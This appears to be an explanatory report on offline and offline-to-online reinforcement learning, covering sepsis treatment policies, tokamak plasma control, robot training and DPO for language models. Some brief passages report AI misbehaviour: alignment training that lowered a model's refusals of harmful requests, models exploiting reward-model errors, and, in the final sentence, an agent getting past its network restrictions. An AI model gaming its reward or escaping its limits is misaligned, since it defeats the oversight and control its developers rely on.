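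Komorowski and colleagues have a stronger reply to this criticism. Jeter and colleagues used their own model, one-hour steps and a small, unusual group of patients, so their policy was not the AI Clinician. Komorowski and colleagues add that one patient is weak evidence and that this case was odd, since the real doctors had also tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours. The example still shows that a similar method can produce a policy that has a high estimated value but makes recommendations an experienced doctor would question.

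The two groups also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted it to include short-term goals, such as healthy blood pressure, because a policy rewarded only for survival may not learn what the drugs do from hour to hour. Komorowski and colleagues replied that earlier trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets, and that treatments which improve short-term measurements can worsen long-term survival. They have a good case, because although a reward for blood pressure would be easier to learn from, a policy could earn it by giving too much fluid.

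Both sides agreed that the AI Clinician was not ready for patients. The reply describes it as "nowhere near ready as a medical device", and the original paper had called for prospective trials. The original paper also noted that the AI Clinician had used some laboratory results from the records that would not have reached doctors in time for their decisions, so the policy would have less information in live use.

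### Shorter time steps

Jeter and colleagues also criticised the four-hour steps. Vasopressors act almost immediately, so within four hours a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives the drug. The record for that step may show normal average pressure and a dose of vasopressor, from which an algorithm could learn to give the drug to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours is "quite coarse", but described it as a first compromise between the available data and the speed of the illness.

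Most later studies of sepsis kept the four-hour steps. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, made the first controlled comparison they knew of, using steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same MIMIC-III patients. They changed three other features of the original design:

- A neural network summarises the patient's whole history, so a state can reflect a trend as well as current measurements.
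- The learner predicts the treatment in the next period from measurements in the current one. The effect of a drug therefore can't appear in the state that is supposed to explain why the doctor gave it.
- BCQ rules out actions that the doctors were unlikely to take.

The policies were hard to compare because each one acts at a different interval. Sun and Tang therefore tested every policy on data divided into each of the four step sizes. To test a four-hour policy on one-hour data, for example, they repeated each of its actions over four one-hour steps.

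Policies with one-hour and two-hour steps had the best and most stable results overall when BCQ used a fixed estimate of the doctors' behaviour. When a neural network estimated that behaviour instead, the pattern across step sizes changed. The study supports trying shorter steps but doesn't show that they are always better.

Shorter steps also make the results harder to trust. Consider a policy that has an independent 90% chance of agreeing with the doctors at each step. Over an 80-hour record, it would agree at every step for about 12% of patients if the steps were four hours long, but for only about 0.02% if they were one hour long. Sun and Tang limited this problem by capping the importance weights, which reduces the variance but adds some bias. They also reported the effective sample size, a measure of how many patients contribute meaningfully to an estimate. Their results are still retrospective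 estimates, so they have the weaknesses at the centre of the 2019 dispute.

### Advice to doctors

Komorowski and colleagues intended the AI Clinician to advise doctors, who would make the final decision, so its effect on patients would depend on which recommendations the doctors followed. If doctors choose the best treatment in 50% of cases and the advice is right in 80%, doctors who follow it in a random half of cases will be right 65% of the time. If they accept the advice mainly when it matches what they already planned, they will hardly improve.

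*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes a direct test of how doctors respond to the AI Clinician, which suggested doses for 24 patient scenarios. The researchers chose 12 of the scenarios to vary how closely the suggestions matched what the original doctors had given. In some, both doses were similar, while in others only the fluid dose or only the vasopressor dose was. This design can separate the influence of familiar advice from that of surprising advice, which matters because a policy can improve on past practice only where it differs from it.

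A second experiment, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), gave critical care physicians AI advice on sepsis cases. Experts rated the possible treatments on a two-dimensional grid, and the highest-rated one counted as optimal. The researchers compared how often physicians chose the optimal treatment with how often they would have chosen it by always accepting the advice. They also recorded whether each physician chose a treatment that the advice mentioned, one next to it on the grid, or something else. Counting only accepted recommendations would miss any cases where the advice shifted a doctor's decision to a neighbouring dose.

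These experiments measure how doctors react to the policy, which no estimate from old records can do. But the outcome is a decision on paper, and the second experiment uses expert opinion as the standard. If the experts share a mistaken belief about fluids, a policy that corrected it would score badly.

None of these sepsis studies let a policy determine a real patient's treatment. A randomised trial with only about 250 patients in each group would have an 80% chance, at the usual 5% significance level, of detecting a fall in the death rate from 16.4% to 8.2%, an effect as large as the one estimated for the AI Clinician. Detecting a more plausible fall of two percentage points would take about 5,100 patients in each group.

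### A live demonstration on a fusion machine

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas hot enough for nuclear fusion. Each experiment, called a shot, lasts only seconds, but machine time is scarce and expensive, and mistakes can be dangerous. Operators keep detailed records of past shots, so tokamaks are a natural application for offline learning. However, a well-known 2022 controller for the TCV tokamak was trained in a physics-based simulator rather than on records of past shots.

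Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, used only historical data to train a controller for the plasma's rotation profile in DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The rotation profile is how fast the plasma rotates at each distance from its core to its edge, and it affects how stable the plasma is. Existing controllers regulate the average rotation. Controlling the whole profile is harder because changing the rotation at one distance affects the rotation at others.

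They trained the controller in four steps:

1. Collect about 18,000 past shots, each with about four seconds of data recorded every 20 milliseconds.
2. Train 25 neural networks on different samples of these shots to predict how the plasma responds to the controls.
3. Pick one network at random for each simulated shot, and let the policy practise in it with PPO, the online algorithm whose simulated robots fell thousands of times.
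4. Add noise to the policy's measurements during practice, to prepare it for imperfect readings from the machine.

The policy controls gas injection, a microwave heating system, and the power and torque of neutral particle beams. Its reward is the negative squared difference between the actual and target profiles at 33 points. PPO interacts only with models learned from the log, so training is still offline. Like NEUBAY, the method has no explicit penalty for uncertainty.

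Before the live test, Sonker and colleagues compared 13 methods in simulations of three past shots with conditions close to those planned for the experiment. PPO had the lowest average error, at 29.5. Behavioural cloning, at 36.5, beat nine of the other 12 methods, including conservative Q-learning (80.8) and implicit Q-learning (54.5). The researchers suggest that conservative penalties made the policies too cautious, given the small dataset and complex task. The comparison probably favoured PPO because it used the same 25 networks as PPO's training environment.

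In the live test, the policy took control 1.5 seconds into a single shot. It quickly adjusted the torque to bring the rotation towards the first target. When the target fell at 3 seconds, the policy slightly reduced the torque and sharply increased the gas, and the rotation dropped. At 4.5 seconds the target changed again, to a profile close to the existing one, and the policy largely stopped adjusting the power and torque. The rotation near the core then jumped for reasons the researchers could not identify. About 0.7 seconds later it moved back towards the target without any contribution from the controller.

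Throughout the shot, the rotation stayed at a consistent distance from its target. Sonker and colleagues call the results promising because the policy responded to each change with a physically sensible combination of controls. The description of the responses is fair, but a single shot gives little information about how well the policy works. The experiment did not compare the policy with another controller or with fixed settings, so it is unclear how much of the change in rotation the policy caused. The reward also measured only how closely the plasma followed its target, so good tracking would not by itself show that the policy avoids instabilities or damage.

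When the researchers simulated the same experiment in their learned models, with a similar pattern of targets, tracking was noticeably better than on the real machine. They attribute much of the gap to differences in the measurements. The training data contained smooth profiles that software had reconstructed after each shot, but during a live shot the policy receives faster, much noisier estimates. The AI Clinician would face a similar problem with laboratory results that arrive late.

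Two other difficulties came from the machine. The heating system and the particle beams did not always respond properly during the session, and a policy trained on normal responses may be unable to compensate. The training data also spanned more than a decade, during which engineers upgraded DIII-D several times, so the same commands no longer have quite the same effects. Adding more shots from the early years could make the learned model less accurate for the present machine.

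### Comparing controllers without the machine

A single live shot can't compare a dozen algorithms, and there isn't enough machine time to test them all. Bao, Sonker and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion*, therefore built a benchmark called RL4F. It replaces DIII-D with a reference model made of 25 neural networks, trained on about 18,000 real shots. They then created the dataset and the test as follows:

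1. Start from the recorded state of a real shot.
2. Replay the control settings that the operators used, but let the reference model predict how the plasma responds.
3. Save the resulting 5,882 simulated shots, with 945,828 time steps, and set aside 300 for tuning and 300 for testing.
4. Train each algorithm on the other 5,282 shots only.
5. Run each policy in the reference model on the 300 test shots, and measure its distance from the target profile.

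The four tasks in the first version are to control the profiles of rotation, density, temperature and pressure. According to Sina Tech's *不上真机，如何评测等离子体控制器？* (December 2026), the NeurIPS conference has accepted a later version with six tasks.

A model-based method had the lowest error on each of the six tasks, but no single method was best on all of them. RAMBO, which trains its policy against a pessimistic model, came first on rotation, but its error was about 2.3 times that of the best method on density and about 3.4 times on temperature. Sina Tech also reports that the best method on each task had about 20% to 55% less error than cloning, although some reinforcement learning methods did worse than cloning.

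The rotation task results can be compared with those from the earlier simulations by Sonker and colleagues, which used the same machine and many of the same algorithms. However, only the methods' ranking by error is comparable, because the two tests used different data, targets and shots.

| Method | Error in the simulations before the live test | Error on the RL4F rotation task |
|---|---|---|
| MOBILE | 32.99 | 26.86 |
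| Cloning | 36.48 | 17.76 |
| RAMBO | 40.05 | 8.03 |
| COMBO | 51.46 | 8.09 |
| BAMCTS | 57.43 | 24.38 |
| TD3+BC | 58.73 | 13.13 |
| MOPO | 84.63 | 8.66 |

The ranking of the methods changed almost completely on RL4F. In the earlier simulations, MOBILE was the only one of these reinforcement learning methods to beat cloning. On RL4F it came last, and four methods that had done worse than cloning now beat cloning easily. MOPO's error went from more than twice that of cloning to less than half. An engineer who used either test to choose a controller for DIII-D would have rejected the method that did best on the other.

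One possible reason is that the earlier methods that learned directly from logs used real records, while those in RL4F learned from shots that the reference model had generated. Simulated data are cleaner, and they come from the same system in which the policies are later tested. The benchmark also gives model-based methods an advantage they would not have on the real machine, because they train networks of the same design as the reference model.

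The reference model can also have errors that the benchmark can't detect. If it underestimates how the plasma reacts to an unusual amount of gas, a policy that exploits this error will score well. Bao and colleagues support the model by pointing out that policies trained on the same ensemble have worked on DIII-D. But that evidence comes from the live experiment by Sonker and colleagues, who reported a single shot and a persistent offset.

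RL4F is still useful for its main purpose because it gives every method the same data and test, so researchers can find weak algorithms cheaply and repeat each other's experiments. The benchmark also shows differences that the average error hides. For example, RAMBO's rotation error was about 17 near the core of the plasma and 6 near the edge. A good result on RL4F is a reason to consider a policy for a live test, where engineers would still need to compare it with an existing controller.

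### The cases by strength of evidence

The table also includes the four-legged robot that Zhu and colleagues trained with SEVPO. Neither that robot's policy nor the DIII-D controller was trained on new data from the real machine.

| Evidence | Cases | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective estimate | The AI Clinician (Komorowski and colleagues); sepsis policies with different time steps (Sun and Tang) | Whether patients would do better under the policy |
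| Experiment with doctors on patient cases | The two studies of AI advice on sepsis | Whether changes in doctors' decisions would help patients |
| Simulator | RL4F (Bao and colleagues); the 13 methods tested for DIII-D (Sonker and colleagues) | Whether the machine behaves like the learned model |
| Shadow running | None of these cases | |
| Live demonstration | Rotation control on DIII-D (Sonker and colleagues); the SEVPO robot (Zhu and colleagues) | How often the policy fails, and for DIII-D whether it beats another controller |
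| Controlled live trial | None of these cases | |

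## What is gained and risked by collecting new data afterwards?

The DIII-D controller finished training before its one live shot, so it could not learn from the offset it left between the plasma and its target. In offline-to-online learning, a policy trained on a log keeps learning from its own actions. Ideally, it starts out better than an ordinary online learner and can correct errors that an offline learner would keep, but its performance often falls just after online learning begins.

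### Why performance drops at the switch

Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, traced this drop to the pessimism of conservative Q-learning (CQL), which can push value estimates far below the return of any real policy. This does little harm offline, where a policy only needs to rank actions correctly. But once the policy starts to act, the estimates for the actions it tries are updated with real rewards, so they rise toward the true scale before the others do.

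Suppose the pretrained policy's usual action in some state is worth 10, but CQL estimates its value at 2. During online training, the policy tries another action worth 5, and after a few trials the estimate for that action is close to 5. The policy then switches to the new action because its estimate is higher, and loses 5 each time until new data raise the estimate for the usual action above 5.

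Nakamoto and colleagues observed this in a simulated task where a robot arm must pick up one object and ignore another. CQL's success rate fell when online training began, then recovered while the average Q-value rose to its true range. IQL and TD3+BC started from a similar level and did not collapse, but they improved slowly. Making IQL's policy updates more aggressive often caused its performance to drop too.

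The drop can be much larger if the task also changes. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the fall from the pretrained score to the lowest score during online training. For HalfCheetah policies pretrained on random data, the score fell by 2.1% on the same task and 17.2% on a new one with Cal-QL, the remedy Nakamoto and colleagues proposed. With HiP3, the paper's own method, it fell by 1.2% and 8.3%. Over 24 runs, the median recovery time was 12,000 steps and the longest was 38,000, or 12 and 38 full-length episodes for a running robot. The paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback during this period.

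Dropping pessimism when online training begins does not reliably improve results. Nakamoto and colleagues pretrained with CQL and then continued with soft actor-critic (SAC), which has no pessimism penalty. Success in two medium-sized mazes rose from about 65% to 98%, but in two large mazes it fell from 36% and 21% to 0. However, *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that keeping CQL's penalty can limit the performance a policy eventually reaches, because the policy has to go beyond the logged behaviour to improve.

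*ANCHOR* also reports that training on new data alone often causes a sharp early drop in performance, which replaying the old data helps to prevent. But a developer may no longer have the old data, for example if a hospital's records have to stay on its own computers. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with policies that include a model of the logged behaviour. If that model kept learning by cloning, it copied the agent's limited new experience and quickly lost the variety of the original data. The agent then explored less, so its Q-function had less useful data to learn from. Freezing the model when training on new data began substantially improved results for three methods on seven groups of OGBench tasks.

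### Calibrating the values

Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL) keeps CQL's pessimism but limits how far it can lower value estimates. It requires the average estimated value of the learned policy's actions in each logged state to be at least V^μ(s), the value of a reference policy μ, which is normally the behaviour policy. The logged rewards that followed each state provide an estimate of this value.

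CQL pushes down the values of actions that its policy favours. Cal-QL replaces Q(s, a) in that part of the loss with

max( Q(s, a), V^μ(s) ).

Once Q(s, a) falls below V^μ(s), the maximum no longer depends on it, so training stops pushing the estimate down. Suppose the logged operators in the example above earned 6 on average from that state. Cal-QL would then keep the estimate for the usual action at about 6 or higher, and the new action worth 5 would no longer look better. An action worth 7 could still look better, although the usual action is worth 10. Calibration therefore protects mainly against actions that are worse than the logged behaviour, and more so when that behaviour is good.

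Nakamoto and colleagues measured the cost of online learning by its regret, the gap between the best possible policy's value and the value of the policy in use, added up over training. They split each gap into two parts:

(best value − estimated value) + (estimated value − actual value).

Pessimism keeps the second part small by avoiding overestimates, but it can make the first part large. Calibration limits the first part.

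The table compares methods on 11 simulated tasks with mazes, a kitchen, a robot hand and a robot arm. It gives average scores out of 100 and average regret per step on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Score before online training | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| CQL, then SAC | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| SAC with the log added to its data, no pretraining | – | 23 | 0.86 |

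Cal-QL's advantage was greatest with narrow data. On the pen-turning task, whose dataset builds on only 25 human demonstrations, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13 while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. On D4RL's running robots, CQL did slightly better, with a final average of 96 against Cal-QL's 90 and less regret. Nakamoto and colleagues found that CQL's values are often already on about the right scale when the data are varied, so there is little for calibration to correct.

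Regret is more informative about safety than the final score because it includes failures during training. On a task scored by success, a regret of 0.22 means 22% of attempts during training failed. But regret counts all failures equally, whether the robot drops a ball or breaks its hand.

### Mixing old and new data from the start

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, asked whether offline pretraining was necessary at all. Their method, RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), starts with an untrained policy and runs an ordinary online algorithm, SAC, with three main changes:

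- Half of every training batch comes from the log and half from the agent's new experience.
- Layer normalisation in the Q-networks limits how high their estimates can go for unfamiliar actions, without steering the policy towards logged ones.
- Ten Q-networks, updated 20 times for every step in the environment, extract more from each piece of data.

The equal split matters most early on. If a log holds 1 million transitions and the agent has added 10,000, a batch of 256 drawn uniformly from both would contain only two or three new transitions. RLPD's batches contain 128, so the agent learns quickly from the results of its own actions. Ball and colleagues found that results were not very sensitive to the exact share of old data, and that half was the best compromise. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) argues that random sampling within each half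 ignores which transitions are useful, and proposes actively selecting the useful ones instead.

RLPD matched or beat the best earlier results on 21 simulated tasks. When opening a door with a robot hand, it scored 2.5 times the previous best. It typically caught up with pretrained methods within about 10,000 steps, and solved all six AntMaze tasks in less than a third of the usual number of steps. It also outperformed earlier methods on the robot-hand tasks with only 22 human demonstrations instead of the full 500 trajectories, but made no progress with those demonstrations when layer normalisation was removed. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for training real robots, uses RLPD as its core algorithm.

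These results weaken the case for offline pretraining where early failures do little harm. But RLPD's policy has to start by acting badly in the real environment, which removes the main safety advantage of learning from a log. Nakamoto and colleagues combined Cal-QL with RLPD's network design and 20 updates per step, and the combination generally matched or exceeded RLPD's final performance with less regret.

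Whether pretraining is worth preserving also depends on how well it worked. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the pretrained policy's performance with that of the dataset. If the policy performs better, protecting it is more important than replaying the log, but if it performs worse, the log is the better source of stability.

### Learning in rounds

In "growing batch" learning, a middle course that Riedmiller used for his underpowered car, the developer retrains the policy offline between rounds of data collection. This corrects mistakes more slowly than continuous online learning, but people can examine each version before it runs. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that this workflow allows independent validation between updates.

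The robotics company Physical Intelligence used this approach to train π∗0.6, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, first pretrained it with offline reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. After training it further on demonstrations of a particular task, they improved it with a procedure called RECAP:

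1. Run the current policy on the task. People label each episode as a success or failure, and in some episodes an expert takes over to correct mistakes.
2. Train a value function on all the data for the task to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. Label an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold, and negative otherwise. Expert corrections always count as positive.
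4. Train the policy to predict every logged action from the situation and its label. When the robot runs, ask for a positive action.

Suppose the value function predicts 100 more steps at one point in an episode and 30 more steps fifty steps later. The robot is now on course to finish in 80 steps instead of 100, so its advantage is 20. If the second prediction were 70, the advantage would be −20. As with Decision Transformer, the user asks the model for good behavior, but here the request is for a good next action instead of a high total return. The value function learns directly from how episodes ended, without bootstrapping. Amin and colleagues concede that this is less optimal than a Q-function, but found it simple and highly reliable.

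Each round starts again from the pretrained model to avoid gradual drift. The results of two rounds were as follows.

| Task | New data per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 episodes without corrections | 50% more successes per hour |
| Assembling boxes | 600 episodes without corrections and 360 with them | Fewer successes per hour after the first round, twice as many after the second |
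| Folding a T-shirt with its collar facing up | 600 episodes without corrections | 97% success from a starting position that often defeated the earlier policy |

On varied laundry and espresso tasks, adding data from the robot more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The baseline had the same offline pretraining and demonstrations, so the improvement came from the new data and the retraining. The algorithm also mattered: on T-shirts and shorts, PPO and advantage-weighted regression, the method IQL uses to extract a policy, performed far worse than RECAP with the same data.

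The box results show that retraining offline doesn't prevent a temporary loss of performance. But a developer working in rounds can detect the loss in tests and keep the old version in service. Amin and colleagues also relied heavily on human supervision, with people labelling outcomes, resetting the scene and stepping in.

The experiments measured success and speed, so mistakes such as spilled coffee were recorded only as failed attempts. *Physical AI* recommends that researchers also report the number of safety incidents and how often people intervened. Even 600 episodes without an accident would rule out only accident rates above about 0.5%, by the earlier calculation for rare harms.

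### Should offline training prepare a policy to adapt?

In a September 2026 position paper, Ni and colleagues argue that the choice of offline method should depend on whether the policy will keep learning. If it will, they want offline training to produce an "adaptive policy prior", a starting policy that can still improve. Such a policy needs a memory of what has happened since deployment, and it must be able to try uncertain actions and change its behavior if they turn out badly.

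This goes further than offline-to-online learning, which usually treats the offline stage as a way to get a good initial score. A policy may also adapt without permanently changing its weights. If it has memory, it can adjust its behaviour during an episode, as in the earlier example of the two slot machines. It can also plan ahead with a learned model or make temporary updates. Developers should therefore judge offline training partly by how well it supports these later adjustments.

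Their main argument is that a conservative policy may be unable to discover what the log left out. If such a policy takes a valuable action once in 10,000 decisions on average, it has only about a 10% chance of trying that action in 1,000 decisions. If it takes the action once in 100, it will almost certainly try it in that time. Online training may not fix this, because it tends to reinforce what the policy already does. They also argue that the world may change after the data are collected, so the best action in the log may no longer be best.

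Ni and colleagues propose evaluating policies by their total return over several episodes. Suppose a fixed policy earns 60 in every episode, while an adaptive one earns 30 in the first and 70 in each later one. The fixed policy is ahead after three episodes, the two are level at 240 after four, and the adaptive policy leads after that. Existing benchmarks rarely evaluate policies this way, and there is little theory about which datasets favour adaptive policies. Removing pessimism also brings back the overestimated values that pessimism was designed to prevent.

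Collecting new data after deployment reintroduces exploration where offline learning was meant to avoid it. A robot that does badly in its first episode in a maze can itself benefit in later ones. In a hospital, the first patient may be harmed so that others benefit, and better overall results do not compensate someone who has died. *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience*, a position paper, concedes this point for healthcare and finance, but maintains that adaptability is compatible with caution because a policy can be averse to risk and still use new evidence to correct itself. This is a reasonable argument for memory and self-correction, but a weaker one for deliberate exploration.

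The most important fact for deciding between the two views in a given application is whether people can detect and reverse a mistake before it does serious harm. A robot that folds a shirt badly can try again, or an expert can take over, but an overdose may be irreversible. Feedback must also arrive in time to be useful. The AI Clinician's reward depended on whether a patient was alive after 90 days, so the policy could not have used it to correct that patient's treatment.

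If mistakes are tolerable, exploration is worthwhile when its expected gain exceeds its expected loss. Suppose an untried action has a 10% chance of being better than the current one by 1 per use and a 90% chance of being worse by 5, and that ten trials are enough to find out which. The expected loss from the trials is 0.9 × 10 × 5 = 45. The expected gain afterwards is 0.1 per use, so trying the action is worthwhile only if the policy will make the decision more than 450 times. Exploration is less valuable if the log already covers the good alternatives and more valuable if the environment is changing.

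For these reasons, a fixed, conservative policy is better suited to dosing in intensive care, with any new data coming from supervised trials. Adaptation is better suited to a warehouse robot that handles soft objects, has a reliable stop button and repeats its task thousands of times a day. For the many applications between these two, learning in rounds has a clear advantage because people can decide before each deployment how much exploration to allow.

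### Fixed and fresh data for language models

Language models allow a large-scale test of the same question. Developers often train them on comparisons, in which a person or another model has marked one of two responses to a prompt as better. The prompt is the state, and the response is the action. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for learning from a fixed set of such comparisons.

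DPO starts from the problem of maximising reward while staying close to a reference model π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training. The best solution gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ),

where x is the prompt, y the response, r its reward and β the strength of the tie to the reference model. Turning this formula round expresses the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities, so there is no need to train a separate reward model. DPO then assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

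−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ] ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, so it can fall even if both become less likely. The lost probability then goes to responses outside the data. In the following example, β is 0.1.

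| Model | Preferred response | Rejected response | All other responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.69 |
| First trained model | 80% | 1% | 19% | 0.50 |
| Second trained model | 20% | 0.01% | 79.99% | 0.38 |

The second model has the lowest loss, although about 80% of its responses are ones that nobody compared. Giving such responses is the language-model version of choosing untried actions, and it happens even though DPO has no Q-function or bootstrapping.

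*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) showed that this happens in practice. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". When they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

Sampling fresh responses can expose such errors. In online DPO, the current model writes new responses, a judge compares them, and the model trains on the new pairs with the same loss. PPO also samples from the current model, but usually scores each response with a reward model. If the second model in the table wrote most of the responses, the judge would soon see the ones missing from the fixed data.

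Controlled comparisons generally favour fresh data. In *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that online methods outperformed offline ones at the same distance from the starting model. Differences in the coverage or quality of the offline data did not convincingly explain the gap, and larger models did not remove it. The offline models became better at telling good responses from bad ones but worse at writing good ones.

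The size of the benefit varies. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. Better preference data helped more, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. A developer with poor preference data may therefore gain more from improving it than from changing the algorithm.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a semi-online version of DPO, which updates the model that writes the responses only at intervals. It performed about as well as fully online DPO on mathematics and on following instructions, and both did much better than offline DPO. For these tasks, at least, most of the benefit of fresh data did not require continuous updates.

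New responses are only as informative as the judgements of their quality. A program can check whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, but a reward model trained on old comparisons has to extrapolate when it scores a new kind of response. The model being trained may then learn to exploit the reward model's errors, much as a policy exploits errors in a learned model of its environment.

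Developers usually train a language model to imitate selected answers before they use reinforcement learning. The 2026 position paper *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience*, by Ni and colleagues, cites evidence that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often the model uses behaviours it already has. If imitation has removed a useful way of solving a problem, fresh sampling may never produce it. The paper recommends tying the model less closely to the narrow set of selected answers, while keeping it close to its broader original knowledge.

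These experiments test the benefits of collecting new data better than the risks, because a bad answer written during training is usually seen only by the judge. That protection weakens when a model can use tools during training, as OpenAI found when one of its agents got past its network restrictions.
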